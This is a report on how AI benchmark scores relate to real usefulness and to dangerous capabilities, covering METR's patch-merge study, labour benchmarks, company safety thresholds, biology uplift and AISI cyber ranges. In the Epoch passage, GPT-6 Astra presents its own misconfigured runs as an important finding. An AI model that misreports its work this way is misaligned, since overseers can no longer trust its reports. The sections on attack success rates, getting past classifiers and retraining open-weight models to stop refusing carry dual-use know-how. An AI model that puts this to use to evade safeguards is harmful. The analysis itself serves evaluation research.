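Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but only about half of those definitions were widely agreed, so roughly 41% of the benchmarks had a stated and uncontested definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 39% took at least some of their items from readily available sources, which can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

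Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

These percentages don't carry over directly to the tests in current launch tables. The review stops in 2024 and gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one. Coding the papers also took a good deal of judgment. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. And a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never checked. But the review is a good reason not to assume that a test measures what its name implies. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that does well on medical exam questions. People may credit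 it with a doctor's expertise, though passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

SWE-bench Verified allows an unusually direct check, because its items come from projects whose maintainers still review code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the items. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

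Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches. METR used this rate as the human baseline and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' merge rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

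To check whether maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR also counted patches that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the gold patches met. The models' adjusted results were still roughly half of their test scores. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

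The study also shows that models with similar test scores can differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 items and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse, and a maintainer would have had good reason to prefer Opus.

METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which is too harsh if the tests are faulty. It checked failed patches for 27 items and found a good patch for only one item, but that is a small sample. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody has published a similar study of the models that score above 90%.

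FrontierCode tries to close the gap by building the maintainer's judgment into the grading. Each task's author looks for loopholes by trying to pass with bad code, and also writes a good solution that differs from the reference to make sure it passes. If a patch uses a different function name from the tests, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which addresses the main fault in SWE-bench Verified's items. Lu and colleagues report that bad patches pass 81% less often on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro.

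That figure comes from the benchmark's own makers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the verdict "Not enough info". The best score on the current version is about 49%, compared with 97% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference is due partly to stricter grading and partly to harder jobs.

### Professional and freelance work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on office work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. The tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

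A model exactly as good as the experts would score a little over 50%, because ties count in its favour. These results therefore look better than human work, but they don't measure how bad the failures are. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, 2.7% of the tasks the AI lost involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. If a model loses half of its comparisons, that is about one task in 75, often enough to get an employee fired even if the rest of their work was good.

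Judgments of quality also depend heavily on taste. Human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, in which models compete on a shared scaffold with access to the web and a command line. In March 2026, its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked GPT-5.4 first with a rating of 1667. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1633, ahead of the larger and more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 with 1606. On the usual scale for such ratings, Sonnet's 27-point lead over Opus means it would win about 54% of their comparisons. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The ratings compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether an employer would accept the work.

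The Remote Labor Index, a much harder test, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for paying clients, in 23 fields including architecture, video production and game design. The model gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The evaluators found 45.6% of the failed work below professional quality and 35.7% incomplete.

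The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives more recent results. The last column shows each percentage as a number of projects.

| Model | Share of projects at professional standard | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
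| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Differences of one or two projects mean very little, but Fable 5's lead is too large to be luck. Its successors would probably do better. Fable 5 still failed on more than 80% of the projects, although it had solved about 80% of the public items in SWE-bench Pro.

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks use tasks that came from professionals and judge the model against a professional's work, but the jobs differ. A GDPval task supplies the background and asks for a document, which is what language models are best at producing. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. They often call for drawings, animations or 3D models, which require the model to use specialised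 software and notice when something looks wrong. Whether GPT-5.2 appears to work at a professional level or to be almost useless to a freelancer's clients therefore depends on which test is cited.

High cost can also make a high-scoring model less useful. Agents' Last Exam turns projects that experts in 55 occupations had already completed into tasks that a program can grade. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who announced the benchmark, placed Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 in the same performance cluster, according to *AI #172*. Fable 5 cost about $15.70 a task, GPT-5.5 about $3.80 and Composer 2.5 about $1.33. Someone with many such tasks would have little reason to pay almost twelve times as much for Fable 5 as for Composer 2.5.

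Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many ordinary tasks. GDPx leaves such tasks out, which makes sense for tracking the frontier, but an office manager choosing a model for routine paperwork would learn more from the approach Kan and colleagues reject.

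### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI published results from testing six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Epoch AI gave each model roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

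*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the models' work if an employee had submitted it.

A quick fact-check would not catch these mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but drew a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, though open models struggled even with those.

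The models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so Epoch is not necessarily 65% of the way to automating these jobs. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

The score also leaves out some successes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay at 65% while models take over more of the work.

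At the time, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch's capabilities index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but GPT-6 Astra had no clear advantage at Epoch's own work. With only 11 tasks, though, a small difference would be hard to see. In November, Hong tested six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the top two on the index. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

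### Developers with and without AI

All of these studies evaluate what a model produces on its own. Most people use models as assistants, so a more direct measure of usefulness is whether people finish their work sooner with a model's help. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

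The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This mismatch is a reason to doubt testimonials, including those that companies publish beside their benchmark tables.

The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The later merge study makes it slightly less surprising. If half of the patches that pass the tests still need work, a developer has to read each one closely and fix any problems, and someone who knows the code well might be faster writing the patch from scratch.

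The trial involved a small group of developers with years of experience in their own projects, who had less to gain from AI than newcomers would. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Returning developers finished tasks an estimated 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits 4% sooner, but both margins of error included no effect. These estimates are probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI is likely to help most with those tasks.

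The 19% slowdown therefore no longer describes AI coding tools, and both trials predate the models on sale at the end of 2026. But the first trial is still good evidence that a model can score well on benchmarks and still slow an expert down.

### Why high scores leave work to do

Part of the gap arises because benchmark makers prefer tasks with definite answers. Of the 445 benchmarks in the Oxford review, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. Agents' Last Exam is based on real projects, but its makers promise objective grading with "no human judges", which rules out work whose quality is a matter of taste. Hong and colleagues compare a model trained to do well on benchmarks to a student whose school teaches to the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

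Test items also come with most of the context a model needs. On SWE-bench Pro, people had written down what the users wanted, and GPT-5 did far worse without those notes. In Epoch's tasks, the models had the background material but still had to decide what mattered in it, and they went wrong most often at that step.

Much of a job may not consist of tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. On Justified Posteriors, the economist Andrey Fradkin argues that much knowledge work is social coordination. Even if a model writes a perfect report, someone still has to persuade the sales department to act on it. This limits how far models can replace workers, though they remain just as useful for writing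 reports.

The last cause is that work which is mostly right may still be unusable. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and a client will accept it only if it meets all of them. If a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one, the share of acceptable reports changes like this:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Share of reports that meet all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
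| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

The client would still reject seven reports out of eight at 90%, but would accept most of them at 99%. On a benchmark with partial credit, that gain would look modest next to the earlier one from 65% to 90%. Real requirements are not independent, so the change would be less sudden in practice. The pattern still fits Hong and colleagues' expectation that the economic effects will grow as models reach an acceptable level on one task after another.

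A person can repair an imperfect report, but the time saved then depends partly on how long checking takes. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write by hand and two hours to check, and the worker rewrites every bad one from scratch. If one model report in five is good enough, the worker spends an average of ten hours per report, two checking and eight rewriting, so the model saves no time. If four in five are good enough, the average total falls to four hours.

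Epoch AI ran into this problem in early 2026, in its first attempt at this kind of test. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked fine but had so many errors of fact and style, even after two rounds of comments, that it was worth nothing to the researcher, who would rather have started again.

### Where higher scores do mean more useful models

Benchmark scores are still informative, since scores and usefulness have risen together over several generations of models. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and also on the Remote Labor Index, where the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. METR's maintainers also accepted more patches from newer models. Merge rates may have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that estimate depends heavily on which models METR includes.

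A score can even understate an improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

Small differences between current models are a much poorer guide. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2, the leader on several indexes, won't be noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. He recommends Fable for work that is unusually hard, complex or long. This is one user's opinion, but it makes sense, because extra ability makes little difference on a task the cheaper model already does well.

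Mathematics is the clearest case where models turned out to be more useful than any score had indicated. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored close to the maximum on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A benchmark whose problems all have known answers could not have shown that a model could do this.

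Mathematics also avoids most causes of the gap. The problem was already stated precisely, and Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to judge whether the proof was good enough. Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that mathematicians soon confirmed that the code compiles.

Even here, the correct result needed more work. A draft of the proof in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to read. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the Lean version had 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000.

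## From test scores to dangerous capabilities

More steps separate a test score from a harm than from a useful piece of work. In a cyberattack, the model needs general ability, and that ability has to extend to a dangerous task, such as turning a software flaw into a way of breaking in. The model also has to give a real attacker uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it than with the other tools available. Then the attack has to do damage despite the victim's defences. (If a model attacks someone on its own, there is no attacker to help, and the chain is one link shorter.)

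| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Benchmarks and capability indices | Whether the ability extends to the dangerous task |
| Ability at a dangerous task | Risk evaluations | Whether a real attacker would gain from it |
| Uplift | Trials in which people work with and without the model | Whether their plans would succeed outside the trial |
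| Damage | Records of real attacks and of flaws in real software | Whether the model made the difference |

A risk evaluation tests whether a model could cause a particular serious harm. Like any other benchmark, it has items, a scaffold and a grader, so chance, leaked answers and faulty items can distort its results.

### Where companies set their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, which is a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and how the company will respond if a model reaches them. The companies set their thresholds at different links in the chain.

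Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in terms of uplift. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns new kinds of weapon, which currently require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of that specialist, from designing to releasing a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19.

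A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the old rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods, then fitting two years of progress into one brings a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to double the rate of progress.

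OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by whether a model can do the dangerous task itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed that it had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might qualify. On 1 September, it placed Astra at this level, which it had not done with any earlier model. By then, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

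Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework critical capability levels. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro under that framework included CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions describe abilities and effects but do not set a passing score on any test. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff weigh the results and decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good.

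Ordinary benchmarks also inform the decisions. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track autonomous software engineering, which it considers an important part of its Preparedness Framework. It warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and says it is still working towards them.

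Suppose a safety case treated a model's coding ability as no cause for concern below 85% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found 82 faulty items, so a model that was an excellent programmer but had no inside knowledge might never score above 84%, and the safety case would wrongly dismiss the concern. Leaked answers could cause the opposite error by lifting a model that had mostly memorised fixes above the threshold.

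### Biology: an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which people used Claude Mythos 5.2 for two biology-related tasks, with 16 participants per task. One task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, presumably chosen as a safe stand-in for viruses that infect people. The other concerned rare earths.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth task said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, the model saved them about 13 working days.

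No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and doing calculations, but poor at judging which technical details mattered or whether an idea was new. The exercise is decent evidence that the model speeds up planning, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could make something that works, because even the best plans looked unlikely to succeed.

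The uplift figures are also estimates by graders and participants. A controlled trial would compare participants with people randomly assigned to work without the model. In METR's controlled trial, software developers misjudged their own speed, so the biology participants' self-assessments may be unreliable too. The estimates could also be too low, because teams had significant trouble with the software around the model and might have produced better reports with a smoother set-up.

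Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the decision. He doubts that this method will give advance warning of a model that does reach the threshold.

### AI research: METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

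The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

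Different reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

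A one-point gain on a capability index may also represent different amounts of progress at different parts of the scale, so a doubling in points gained per year is not necessarily the doubling in progress that Anthropic's threshold requires.

METR had other evidence, but in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Both points support METR's judgment, but readers can't check that judgment against the redacted evidence.

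Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works out how much AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves to double overall progress. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If growth in computing power stays the same, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure:

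required labour speed-up ≈ (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so Cotra's rough estimate for the current speed-up is ten.

The squaring comes from the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for two thirds of the result, the power would be 1.5 and the range about 3 to 5. Cotra notes that her figure fits Anthropic staff's informal reports of a twelvefold speed-up, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

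The decision about the threshold depended on small differences. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

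On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card (safety report) for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Cotra and Mowshowitz both think the observed progress was already enough to meet the threshold.

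Anthropic's policy treats faster AI research as a warning, though not a catastrophe in itself, because other dangerous capabilities could then arrive very quickly, leaving less time to test for them.

### Cyberattacks: AISI's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses two kinds of cyber test. One kind, narrow tasks, covers single skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, at four levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". In one published comparison, AISI gave models 70 such tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text.

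AISI's cyber ranges are closer to a real attack. Each is a simulated network of several computers with flaws arranged in a sequence. The model starts on the network with an objective and has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the multi-step simulations. On a second range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

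The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. No security team watches for intruders, and setting off alarms doesn't lower a model's score. AISI acknowledges both limits, which a reader quoted in the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. An attack that succeeds in such a test might fail within minutes at a company with a good security team. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

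### Why a failed attack proves so little

A low score on a risk evaluation is reassuring only if the evaluators did a good job of elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The model might have scored higher with more attempts, more tokens or a better scaffold.

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 6% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), so the zeros on Cooling Tower don't establish that the other models can never complete it. If AISI had given Mythos Preview only one attempt, the model would have had about a 70% chance of failing too.

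The way evaluators count attempts has a large effect on scores. OpenAI counts a scenario on its cyber ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts works. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would solve a scenario 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This suits a safety test, since an attacker may be able to try again. But each failed attempt against a live network may alert the defenders, so the single-attempt rate can be closer to an attacker's actual success rate.

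Some tests also contain impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, a model has to use each of 898 real flaws to run its own code on the target, but the benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. A model that scored 50% would therefore have succeeded on roughly three quarters of the feasible tasks.

High scores have a different weakness, because test designers often remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. ExploitGym gives the model a description of the flaw and switches off standard security protections. A pass proves that the model can write a working exploit under those conditions, but not that it could have found the flaw, got past the protections or escaped notice. Failing at any one of these could stop a real attack.

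Evaluators should therefore follow up a low score by trying harder to make the model succeed, and a high score by testing the model on a more realistic target.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

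Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means taking advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

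The sceptics' comparison had two problems. Some results for Mythos Preview came from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference until harder tests came out. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about damage, the last link in the chain, and doesn't show how capable either model was. Attackers may not have used GPT-5.5 well, or defences and safeguards may have held.

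It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as thorough a search. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

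Reports from people who tried the model vary. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as equal to elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

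Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's main advantages in that work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. These advantages could still matter a great deal, because people have to check whatever a model reports.

In Epoch AI's October figures, Mythos Preview has 165 points on the cybersecurity index, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 162 and GPT-5.4 with 157. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have since passed it, both with 171. Epoch advises caution because some values are based on only a few tests.

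Mythos Preview was also at or near the top on general measures in April, but the size of its lead varied. It held the record on SWE-bench Verified with 93.9%. On GPQA Diamond it led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 94.5% to 94.3%, according to the website *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* That gap is less than half a question on a 198-question test. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter post, calculates that the model represented more than eight months of progress on Anthropic's version of the general index in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6.

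By that last measure, Mythos Preview was about six months ahead of schedule in general ability, close to its seven-month lead in exploit development. The comparison is rough, because one figure is measured from the previous model and the other from a long-term trend. But it suggests that much of the leap in hacking came from greater general ability, which is apparently Anthropic's explanation too.

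In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz disputes that the general trend broke, arguing that the elapsed time and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models account for the improvement. He still thinks the model crossed a threshold at which its cyber abilities became frightening. If he is right, a danger can appear suddenly even when progress on general tests is steady, because an ordinary improvement can make an attack possible.

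### How general scores mislead

Strong general scores can lead people to overestimate a specific danger. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the corrected set of olympiad mathematics problems with one of the two graders, yet it completed no attacks on CyScenarioBench. Claude Opus 4.8 later completed 16.6% of its attempts on that test, and Mythos Preview 29.2%. As with other such results, better elicitation might have raised Gemini's score, but nobody could have predicted the zero from its mathematics score.

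Open models may be another example. In May, Epoch AI found that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. On the cybersecurity index in October, they trailed by six to seven months. Judging their hacking ability by the general index would therefore have overstated it by two or three months. However, the overall gap between open and closed models may have widened between May and October, and the open model GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks.

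A model with an unremarkable general score can also be dangerous. None of the nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index involves hacking, so if a company trained a model to be much better at hacking and no better at anything else, the model's score on that index would stay the same. Even if one of ten equally weighted tests measured hacking, a 30-point gain on that test would raise the overall score by only 3 points, which a reader could easily mistake for a routine update.

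## Why risk also depends on behaviour, safeguards and access

Two models with the same hacking ability can pose very different risks, depending on their safeguards, who can use them and how they tend to behave. Even a perfect test of hacking ability would therefore not show how dangerous a model is.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz explains that Mythos differs only in having looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An attacker using Fable would have to get past its classifiers, programs that scan a session and intervene if it looks like an attack.

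Some safeguards pass a flagged request to a weaker model, called a fallback, instead of refusing it. This can change a benchmark score. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2's 65 points under the label "Max, Default Fallback", so the score is for the model together with its fallback.

Suppose a safeguard flags 10 of the 100 tasks in a test. The strong model solves 72 of the other 90 and could solve 5 of the flagged ones. The weaker model can solve only 2 of those. The same strong model can then get four different scores:

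| Treatment of the 10 flagged tasks | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model answers, with the safeguard off | 77 of 100 | 77% |
| The weaker model answers | 74 of 100 | 74% |
| The safeguard blocks them, and they count as failures | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| The evaluator leaves them out | 72 of 90 | 80% |

Leaving the tasks out gives the highest score here because they are harder than the rest. OpenAI left such tasks out of its comparison with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam.

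If a safeguard passes flagged tasks to a weaker model, the effect on a general test score is probably small, because the safeguard flags few tasks. On a hacking test, it might flag nearly all of them, and the score would then mostly be the weaker model's. That score would reflect the product customers get, but it could badly understate what the underlying model can do. UK AISI disables some safety filters when it measures ability, according to its *Incident Report*.

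### Open-weight and unreleased models

A company can enforce its safeguards only while it controls the computers that run the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't close an attacker's account or recall the files.

Developers can try to protect a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, the filtering was effective but might be undone by fine-tuning, which is further training by a user.

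Open-weight models are still weaker than the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI found a six-to-seven-month gap on its cybersecurity index, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 points compared with 171 for the leaders. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so their estimates don't show that the gap has since widened.

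GLM-5.3 is 5 points below Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. An attacker who needs slightly less ability than that might well prefer GLM-5.3 to a stronger model that keeps blocking the attack. The delay before attackers can download models comparable to the strongest ones is still valuable, because defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws first.

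The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Customers can't misuse these models. Public leaderboards don't include them, so the highest published score is only a minimum estimate of what the best existing model can do. An unreleased model can still cause harm during the company's own tests.

### Four incidents during Anthropic's tests

Ability tests measure what a model can do when someone sets it a task. They don't measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do, including things nobody asked for.

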